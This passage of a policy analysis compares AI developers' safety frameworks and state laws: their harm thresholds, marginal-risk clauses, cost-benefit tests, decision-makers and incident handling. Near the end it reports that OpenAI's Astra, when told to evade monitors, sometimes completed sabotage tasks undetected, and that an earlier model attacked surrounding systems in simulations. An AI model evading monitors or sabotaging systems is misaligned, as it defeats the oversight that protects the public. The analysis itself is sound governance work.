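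"Plausible" means somebody can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. This requirement sensibly excludes vague fears, but also harms whose causes nobody has worked out yet. For example, if teenagers' mental health worsened in a country where chatbots had become popular, researchers might need years to establish whether the chatbots were responsible.

The requirement that a risk be measurable, which leaves nuclear weapons without thresholds, also makes it harder to set a threshold for emotional reliance. This is when a person depends on a chatbot for company or support in a way that harms them. Such reliance develops over weeks or months between one person and the model, and a test before release can imitate that only crudely.

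The severity criterion excludes the man with chest pain and most other harm to individuals. But a capability can meet the criterion even if its typical harm is small, because OpenAI requires only a plausible scenario in which the harm is severe enough. Most cyberattacks kill nobody, but cybersecurity qualifies because a few could be disastrous.

A "net new" outcome is one that nobody could have brought about with the tools of 2021. Much ordinary fraud and discrimination fails this test, as do many fake sexual images of real people, which software could already produce. OpenAI softens the test by also considering the outcome's scale, the kind of person behind it and the cost. A swindler holding three million tailored conversations at once would therefore count as new, because no swindler could do that in 2021. The fixed date also helps the people at risk, since a danger still counts as new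 even if earlier AI models already created it.

Finally, people must feel the severe harm immediately, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it. This excludes slow harms that somebody could remedy. If an agency wrongly refuses a woman her disability benefit, it can pay her the arrears later, so her loss looks remediable. But if she was evicted in the meantime, the arrears will not restore her home. Under OpenAI's wording, a remedy only has to be feasible, and a person can go without one for years because nobody provides it.

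### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. The first version's Critical threshold, which Mowshowitz quotes, described content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said under the old rules that it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, so a high persuasion rating could have blocked a release.

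In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI's main reason for the removal was that persuasion did not fit its criteria and its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for showing where digital content came from, and to its support for state legislation on the subject.

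OpenAI still addresses the issue. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and its policies prohibit using them for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI also continues to investigate influence operations.

Mowshowitz found the argument unpersuasive. He accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but denied that this "gets OpenAI off the hook" for its own part. He also put the question to o3, then one of OpenAI's models, and got the answer that the reasoning was logically coherent but strategically unconvincing and that OpenAI should restore persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but the recommendation is hard to dismiss because OpenAI created its research categories for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet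 all five criteria. Listing persuasion there would have committed OpenAI only to studying the threat and improving its measurements, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it left persuasion out.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) reached the opposite conclusion and added harmful manipulation to its framework, building on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The two companies face the same danger, so the difference must lie largely in which harms each is willing to count and how confident each is that it can measure them.

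Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI's bar is set in deaths, injuries and dollars, which does not measure the loss of a fair vote. Someone could win an election by deceiving millions of voters without killing anyone or destroying any property, and the deception would score close to zero. Even in those units, OpenAI's case that persuasion falls short is not obvious, because incitement to ethnic violence can kill thousands and the severity criterion requires only one plausible scenario of that size. OpenAI does not assess persuasion against each of its five criteria, so readers cannot tell which ones it thinks persuasion fails.

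Harmful manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but without tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because their success depends on audiences, fake accounts and repetition, which laboratory tests mostly lack. But the approach defines no test result for manipulation that would hold a model back.

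### Four invented cases

The following cases put the numbers and the other conditions to work.

| Case | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people die in one incident | Below the bar | Above the bar | Above the bar, but only if the model acted in one of the three ways | Probably below |
| 200 people die after separate conversations over a year | Below the bar | Not a single incident | Not a single incident | Probably below |
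| 3 million people lose $300 each to separate frauds | Below the bar | Below the bar and not a single incident | Below the bar and not a single incident | Probably below |
| An agency wrongly refuses benefits to 100,000 people | Almost no countable harm | Outside the listed risks | Outside the three conditions | Probably below |

Whether SB 53 or OpenAI's legal document covers the 60 deaths depends on how they happen. If a terrorist killed the 60 people with a nerve agent made with a model's expert help, SB 53 would apply. If a criminal directed a model through each stage of an attack on a hospital's computers, SB 53 might not apply, because a human supervised the model throughout, but OpenAI's document would. If the hospital's own software used a model to calculate doses and got them wrong one night, neither document would clearly apply. An accidental dosing error is not murder or assault,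 and it doesn't fall under any of OpenAI's four categories of cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

The 200 people who die after separate conversations could be patients like the man with chest pain who did not survive. Their deaths are four times California's threshold, but they did not die in a single incident. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer might argue that one faulty update to the model was the incident that killed them all. Even then, the deaths would have to meet one of the law's three conditions, and none of them covers bad medical advice.

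Unlike SB 53, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require severe harm to come from a single incident. If 2,000 people died in this way in a year, the total would arguably reach OpenAI's threshold, even though that voluntary threshold is far higher than the legal one. Under SB 53, the deaths would remain 2,000 separate incidents with one death each. The framework's other criteria might still exclude them, particularly the requirement that the capability be measurable, since these deaths come from a model's mistakes.

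The frauds cost their victims 3,000,000 × $300 = $900 million. Even if one model ran the whole scheme without supervision and a court treated it as a single incident of theft, the loss would be $100 million short of California's bar. The model would have to defraud another 333,334 people to exceed it. OpenAI's voluntary bar is $200 billion, and $900 million is less than half of one per cent of that. A dollar total also doesn't show who lost the money, and a $300 loss that only annoys some people can make others miss a rent payment.

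The refused benefits fit the bars worst. If each person lost $500 a month for six months, the total would be $300 million, and the agency could repay it. An agency could refuse ten million people without adding to the count of deaths and injuries, although some of them might well fall ill as a result. The main wrong is that a public body denied people something they were entitled to. None of the four bars measures that, although the EU Code of Practice lists fundamental rights among the risks developers should consider. In fairness to the developers, the agency chose to use the model for these decisions and is better placed to notice the errors.

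### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their magnitude. This is a serious argument, as a comparison of expected deaths shows. Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that an AI model enables a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5,000 deaths a year, 25 times as many as from the separate conversations. Yet in almost every year no such pandemic happens, so there are no lawsuits from families, news reports of deaths or complaints for managers to answer. A safety team that responded to the harms it could see would spend nearly all its time on the separate conversations, even though they cause fewer expected deaths. A high bar keeps those cases from crowding out work to protect the people a pandemic would kill.

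Developers can also correct many smaller harms after release. If a chatbot gives bad advice about chest pain, the company can find the error and retrain the model to protect later patients. It cannot rely on this approach for an engineered pandemic, because the first failure may be too large to recover from. Strict precautions before release matter most for harms of this kind, and OpenAI's criterion about irremediable harm reflects this.

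A much lower bar could also make the framework useless. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will be connected to some deaths, as cars and common medicines are. If one death were enough to stop a release, the company would either never release anything or learn to ignore the rule. Withholding the chatbot would also harm people, including those it would have correctly told to go to hospital. Doctors' regulators, consumer protection agencies and courts have long dealt with ordinary injuries and frauds, while no established institution was checking whether chatbots could help somebody build a biological weapon.

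These arguments justify reserving the most drastic measures, such as halting development, for the largest harms. They are less convincing as a reason to publish no limit for smaller ones. A developer could set a high bar for halting a model and a lower one for delaying its release while engineers fix a fault. Correction after release comes too late for the first victims, whose deaths are as irreversible as deaths in a pandemic. Smaller harms can also go unnoticed. Somebody who loses a benefit may never find out that an AI model was involved, and 200 families who don't know of each other may each think their case was a freak accident.

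### Where developers deal with self-harm and emotional reliance

OpenAI's defence also relies on its other safety work, which it says covers many harms below the bar. Self-harm and emotional reliance are two of the harms this work addresses. A 15-year-old might talk to a chatbot every night for months, stop seeing her friends and begin to mention suicide. If she died, it would be a single death after a slow decline in which other people could have intervened. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor either state law would cover it.

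OpenAI faces a series of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). It has responded mainly through its products and its rules for how models behave. In December 2025 it updated the Model Spec for users under 18, according to Curry's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (2025), and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens.

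In *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Bonifacic (2026) reported that Common Sense Media, an outside organisation, found failures in five key areas after extensive testing.

At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced further safeguards, including a feature that automatically ends a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may suspend the account. Since July, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These measures mostly concern danger to others. Ending the conversation would probably be the wrong response to the 15-year-old, who might have nobody else to talk to that night.

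OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported that the first will appear in early 2027 and cover July to December 2026. It will address violence prevention, how well the safeguards work, and "other community safety issues", which could include self-harm. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, because the reports would give outsiders regular information about harms far below the severity bar.

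The report's usefulness will depend on figures that OpenAI has not committed to publishing. Rijo noted that the announcement lists no metrics, such as the number of conversations that ChatGPT ends or the error rate of the system that estimates users' ages. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, but without the number of threats it detected, or the total for an earlier quarter, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is nearly all the credible cases or a small fraction of them.

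The other difference from the Preparedness Framework is that neither a usage policy nor the Model Spec works like a capability threshold, which a developer must address before release. A usage policy lets a company suspend a user, and the Model Spec guides how OpenAI trains a model. The Community Safety Report will describe harm after it has happened, possibly half a year or more later. OpenAI's releases come much faster. Between 7 October and 9 November 2026, its newsroom listed an update to two GPT-6 models, a safety document for a third and the launch of a fourth.

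OpenAI can still hold a model back because of smaller harms. In 2025 it said that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, but it did not announce a level at which they would have to. If a new model deepened emotional reliance in twice as many teenagers as the last one, OpenAI would use its own judgement to decide whether to release it. Its rules would require safeguards before release if the same model reached the High threshold for biological weapons, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

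## What a developer may weigh against the harm

Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to decide how much of the danger its safeguards must remove before work continues. A threshold can be defined by deaths among the public, while the rule for acting on it also allows the developer to weigh the model's benefits, what rivals are doing or the drawbacks of delay. Two companies with identical thresholds for biological weapons could therefore expose the public to quite different risks.

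### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" test

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level can be released only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, considers the model's abilities, the threat model and the evidence that the safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

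OpenAI's test leaves out the model's benefits, which favours the people at risk. Read literally, it requires the same safeguards for a model that would earn OpenAI $10 billion as for one that would earn nothing. But OpenAI requires safeguards to reduce the risk "sufficiently" without putting a number on it. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, one manager might call that sufficient and another might not, and either could be swayed by how much the company wanted the release. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. This is sensible when two safeguards work equally well, but the wording doesn't settle which one the group should choose when the less disruptive one is slightly weaker.

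Rivals come into the decision in two ways. In the ordinary test, the group takes account of the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. There is also a separate clause on marginal risk. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only on three conditions:

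- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are worth having, especially the second, which would at least let outsiders know that OpenAI had used the clause. The third is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could satisfy it with very modest safeguards if the other developer had almost none. The only other check would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

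The clause also departs from the fixed 2021 baseline OpenAI uses elsewhere, because a rival's dangerous release could reduce the safeguards a threshold requires.

### Anthropic's move away from an absolute limit

Up to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. This limit generally applied whatever other companies did, but it always had an exception. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, traces how that exception widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it was enough that another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the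 grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the absolute limit, citing a collective action problem. It argues that what matters to society is the total risk from AI, which depends on many developers. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic doesn't think this has happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

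Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic also thought that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to meet the highest requirements. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the strictest of its own security standards for model weights as "currently not possible".

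The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry varies with the danger. For known biological weapons, it will keep or improve its existing protections, and it expects to meet its recommendation. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but its own plans are mainly security research, monitoring, testing and reporting.

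Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses residual risk and explains, in a "risk-benefit determination", whether the benefits justify that risk. A large enough benefit could therefore justify a larger risk, whereas the old commitment required every model to meet the same safety standard, even one that might help cure a disease.

Anthropic sets conditions on marginal-risk arguments. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model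 poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the overall risk.

Comparison with competitors can also make Anthropic stricter. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary. But neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless. Anthropic's argument is about this case, which may well be the usual one in a crowded field. Where neither promise applies, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

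GovAI initially reacted negatively to version 3.0, but less so after closer study. It worried mainly that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. A pause would have been a costly public signal that the danger was serious. A Risk Report that found the risk unacceptable but defended the release anyway would not have the same effect. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments without publishing more in return.

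GovAI, however, thought the collective action problem was real and doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI concluded that honesty about these constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. It still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

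GovAI's conclusion is reasonable if the old promise was empty. However, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objected that many people had relied on that promise in making important decisions. Before the change, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now begins with weaker ones and adopts stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

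### Google DeepMind and Meta

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind argued in the September 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Besides making an exception for open release, it allowed itself to adjust its recommended security levels if a model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. In an earlier version, it went further and said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind also says its risk assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

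Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model met the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a terrorist through producing a nerve agent. If one model didn't exist, the terrorist could use the other, so on a literal reading neither is critical. The test in Meta's April 2026 framework is whether a model would substantially contribute to the scenario, which both models would. Under the earlier framework, Meta would also consider benefits when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold.

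### Ten developers and a hundred deaths

If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, a developer that refuses him may spend a great deal of money and save nobody. This is the case for comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Williams and colleagues accept this logic and the use of marginal risk in general. Comparing a new model with a world without AI models, or with the models of 2023, shows how much danger it adds. But they object to using a competitor's current model as the baseline.

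A company that wants to lower its safeguards on this basis has to show that the competitor's model has crossed the threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that the change won't meaningfully raise the total risk. None of this is easy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Competitors also keep some of their safeguards secret.

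The claim about total risk holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The reasoning fails more clearly for accidents, because more people receive dangerous health advice as more people use a poorly protected model, and the man with chest pain is no better off if another company's chatbot would have made the same mistake.

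Suppose ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people. Each adds 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year, and together they add about 100. If one developer stopped, it would save ten people a year on average, whatever the other nine did. Yet that developer could truthfully call its share marginal, because about 90 expected deaths would remain. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

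Now suppose that the attackers need only one poorly protected model and that any of the ten will do. The expected toll is still 100 deaths a year. If one developer improves its safeguards, the attackers go to another and nobody is saved, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. Yet all ten could save 100 people a year by improving their safeguards together. Anthropic's collective-action argument is strongest in this case, because a developer that paused alone would achieve little. Marginal risk is also most misleading here as a measure of harm, because ten correct assessments would add up to zero. Anthropic's undertaking to report absolute risk therefore matters, since otherwise no developer would report the 100 deaths.

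Most real dangers probably lie between these two cases, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to believe the second case applies.

The baseline can also rise over time. If the ten developers each added another 0.1 points every year and compared themselves with the previous year's level, the yearly chance of the event would rise by five percentage points in five years, though no company would have reported an increase of more than 0.1 points in any year. Williams and colleagues call this gradual version a "boiling frog" dynamic. In the faster version, one careless company lowers its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive. The Frontier Model Forum has itself warned of "risk creep".

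### Benefit to the world and benefit to the company

Anthropic aims for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". By that standard, its profits shouldn't count as a benefit in themselves, but what its customers gain from its products should. Public benefits that depend on the company's commercial success are harder to judge.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, relied heavily on benefits of this kind. It judged the risk from each of its main threat models to be low and concluded that Anthropic's work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do good. The report said Anthropic can do this mainly by putting extra effort into useful applications, making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and informing governments and the public about AI. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for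 nonprofits, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, and published research on making models safer.

Anthropic argues that it could not do much of this without being one of the leading developers. It may be right, since a company without a frontier model would find it hard to show that safeguards work on one, and policymakers might take its warnings less seriously. But if staying at the frontier counts as a public benefit, so does almost anything that helps Anthropic compete, including a release that mainly wins customers from OpenAI. Anthropic does write that it would not preserve its position "at all costs".

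One way to separate the benefits to Anthropic from the benefits to the public is to imagine that all of Anthropic's customers moved to a competitor with equally good models and safeguards. Anthropic would lose its revenue, but the customers would lose very little. The world might still lose some safety research and a well-informed voice in politics, and only that loss should count in favour of keeping Anthropic at the frontier. The Risk Report contains enough information to sort the benefits this way, but it doesn't estimate their size, so a reader can't tell whether the public benefits alone would justify the risk or how much each release adds to them.

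Anthropic also acknowledged that it may help other developers build dangerous systems sooner, whether by showing that powerful models are profitable or through leaks or copying. It could not say whether this does more harm than good overall. That leaves a large gap in a cost-benefit test, because the main benefit and the main uncertainty both come from Anthropic's place at the frontier.

The finding that risks were low also rested on limited evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic had relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff to judge whether its best model could automate research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* later reported that Anthropic had admitted that, before April 2026, somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Anthropic's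 staff reviewed the most suspicious conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the vendor route was apparently open when the company declared the risk low in February. Its August report again concluded that its models passed the societal test, according to an article on the investment site Webull.

The other developers give less detail. Google DeepMind's clause on open release mentions benefits without specifying who receives them. A free model helps researchers who could not otherwise afford one, but it can also draw software developers towards Google's other products. OpenAI avoids this problem in principle because its test gives benefits no formal place, but if benefits influence how OpenAI interprets the word "sufficiently", readers cannot see it.

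### People who bear the risk and receive no benefit

Even a perfect estimate of the benefits to the world would leave out who receives them. Suppose the ten developers' models, which cause 100 expected deaths a year, also save 500 lives through better medical advice. Half the world's people use the models and the other half have no access, but the deaths fall equally on both halves. The people without access then bear 50 expected deaths a year and get none of the medical advice.

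| Group | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the models | 500 | 50 | 450 saved |
| People without access | 0 | 50 | 50 lost |
| Everybody | 500 | 100 | 400 saved |

The models pass a societal cost-benefit test, with a net gain of 400 lives. But the people without access would be better off if the models didn't exist. If both groups shared the medical benefits equally, each would gain a net 200 lives and the total would still be 400. The total therefore doesn't show whether people run a risk for their own benefit or for somebody else's.

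This objection doesn't show that developers should never impose such a risk. Hardly any new technology could meet a standard that allows no one to be made worse off. Plane crashes, for example, sometimes kill people on the ground who have never flown. People without access to a model may also benefit indirectly, for example if a scientist uses it to develop a vaccine that later reaches them. Some of the benefits Anthropic claims, such as safer practices across the industry, would protect people who never use its products. And if the alternative is a more dangerous model from a careless competitor, even people without access may be better off if Anthropic competes.

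These claims are about particular people, though, so a developer has to support them with evidence about those people. Economists sometimes defend a policy on the ground that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. This defense works poorly when the losers have died and can't be compensated, and Anthropic's risk-benefit determination doesn't require anyone to pay compensation. Anthropic could publish an honest determination with accurate figures, and it still wouldn't show the 50 people without access.

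### How OpenAI applied its rule to Astra

OpenAI's most demanding rule was first seriously tested in 2026. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this rule in April 2025, it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

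On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. By 18 August, according to OpenAI, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released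 it on 3 September.

OpenAI therefore slowed down, at considerable sacrifice, but it didn't halt. Whether it broke its rule depends on how one reads the instruction. In OpenAI's favour, it announced only a suspicion in August, and it set stricter controls at the same time. By the formal designation in September, it had safeguards it considered sufficient. On the other hand, the framework requires additional safeguards during development even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and a list of controls for one model is not obviously a "standard". The update OpenAI had expected to make first had still not appeared by early November. A member of the public who read the word "halt" in 2025 would probably have expected more than a partial pause.

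*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written before the release, describes a general pattern that fits this case. Mowshowitz takes companies' safety documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or work around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He thought that both Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed like good decisions about releases, but he wanted them to honour thresholds even when inconvenient, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

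OpenAI had substantial evidence in favor of releasing Astra. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its restrictions, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when run without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring and initially restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, so the company accepted some inconvenience to its customers for the sake of safety.

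However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. None of the published percentages is an estimate of how likely Astra is to contribute to severe harm, so a reader can't work out how much residual risk OpenAI accepted when it found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger.

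To its credit, OpenAI's announcement did not use the marginal-risk clause to justify the decision. The company stressed Astra's value to people who defend computer systems, and planned to widen their access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A large hospital with a security team could use that access to find and fix weaknesses in its systems. A small clinic with old software and nobody to install the fixes might face the same attackers without that help. OpenAI's test doesn't require the company to consider the clinic separately.

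## Who decides, who is consulted and what injured people can do

Nobody from the small clinic takes part when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the decision.

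At Anthropic, staff experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision, except where the case rests heavily on marginal risk and Anthropic requires their approval. The Trust can also call for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

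| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses and recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Which outsiders advise | Academics, other experts, industry bodies, governments, "other stakeholders" | Trusted experts, outside reviewers |
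| What role affected people have | Users and others can report incidents | None stated |

In both companies, the people who make the final decision work for the business that gains from a release, so it matters who can challenge them. Anthropic helps its employees do so by sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, accepting anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, and promising that non-disparagement agreements won't stop anyone from raising safety concerns. An Anthropic employee with a safety concern therefore has a much clearer route to the board than a member of the public does.

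### Whom the developers consult

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the longer list of advisers. When the company assesses whether a capability could cause severe harm, it draws "where appropriate" on academic researchers, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum, the US government, the European Commission and other government agencies. OpenAI also says it "may" seek input from outside experts and "other stakeholders". That last phrase could include patients or small clinics, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to consult them.

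Users appear in the part of the framework about incidents. OpenAI may learn of a problem from a support ticket or an external reporting form, so the man with chest pain could tell the company what had happened to him. But by then he would already have been injured, and nobody would have asked him beforehand how much risk of bad medical advice he was willing to accept.

OpenAI came closer to consulting affected people in December 2025, when it planned a Frontier Risk Council. Coulton (2025) reported in Bloomberg that experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners on the council would work closely with OpenAI's teams. Someone who defends a hospital's network knows things a model developer doesn't, such as how many weeks the hospital needs to install a fix. However, the organisations most exposed to attack often have no security team, so they would have nobody to send.

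There is a reasonable case for leaving the public out. An engineered pandemic could affect anyone, and a company can't consult everyone on Earth. Some details of the threats have to stay secret. Elected governments can speak for their citizens, and they have intelligence agencies and laboratories that can assess the danger.

This argument is strongest for weapons, but it has gaps even there. OpenAI names the US government and the European Commission, but most people who could die in a pandemic live outside the United States and the European Union. For other dangers, a developer can often identify an exposed group in advance, such as small hospitals with old software or companies that, like Hugging Face, host material for testing AI models.

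### What outside reviewers can supply

Anthropic wants outside reviewers who know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. It excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers can't have close personal ties to its staff. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publish their view of its evidence, its reasoning and the passages Anthropic withheld from the public. These experts can catch weaknesses a layperson would miss, as when METR noticed how heavily Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 employees.

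Anthropic requires a full review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, a review happens only if the Trust requests one or Anthropic chooses to have one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and calls the practice an experiment.

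Even an early review with full access would answer only some of the questions that matter to the people at risk. A good reviewer might establish that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack on clinics by 1 in 1,000. But expertise in testing models gives the reviewer no special authority to say whether the clinics' patients should have to bear that risk for other people's benefit, because that isn't a technical question. Anthropic chooses reviewers partly because they have no stake in the outcome, which makes them more credible judges of the evidence but poor substitutes for people who do have a stake.

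### What happens after an incident

Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, a report may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the reported problem is a safety incident and how serious it is, and alert the relevant teams. They contain the problem, investigate its cause and impact, and fix the underlying fault. OpenAI then decides whether a law requires it to tell the authorities and whether any other "external outreach is advisable".

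The laws mostly require reports to the state. California allows 15 days, and CPO Magazine describes a 72-hour limit in Illinois for critical safety failures. A state that receives a report can investigate or warn others, but the injured person may not be told anything.

In September 2026 OpenAI also began to disclose more incidents voluntarily. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure in which any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties generally take longer, which is reasonable because publishing an unrepaired flaw could expose other people to attack. But unless OpenAI issues an early notice, the public may wait longest to hear about the incidents that affected somebody outside the company.

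In its framework, OpenAI does not promise to notify everyone who was harmed or to compensate them. None of the eight governance measures in Anthropic's policy gives an outsider a way to report an injury or claim a remedy. Article 27 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires some deployers to plan for complaints. Other laws may fill part of the gap, for instance when a company leaks personal data, but neither framework specifies what an injured person is owed.

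### The break-in at Hugging Face

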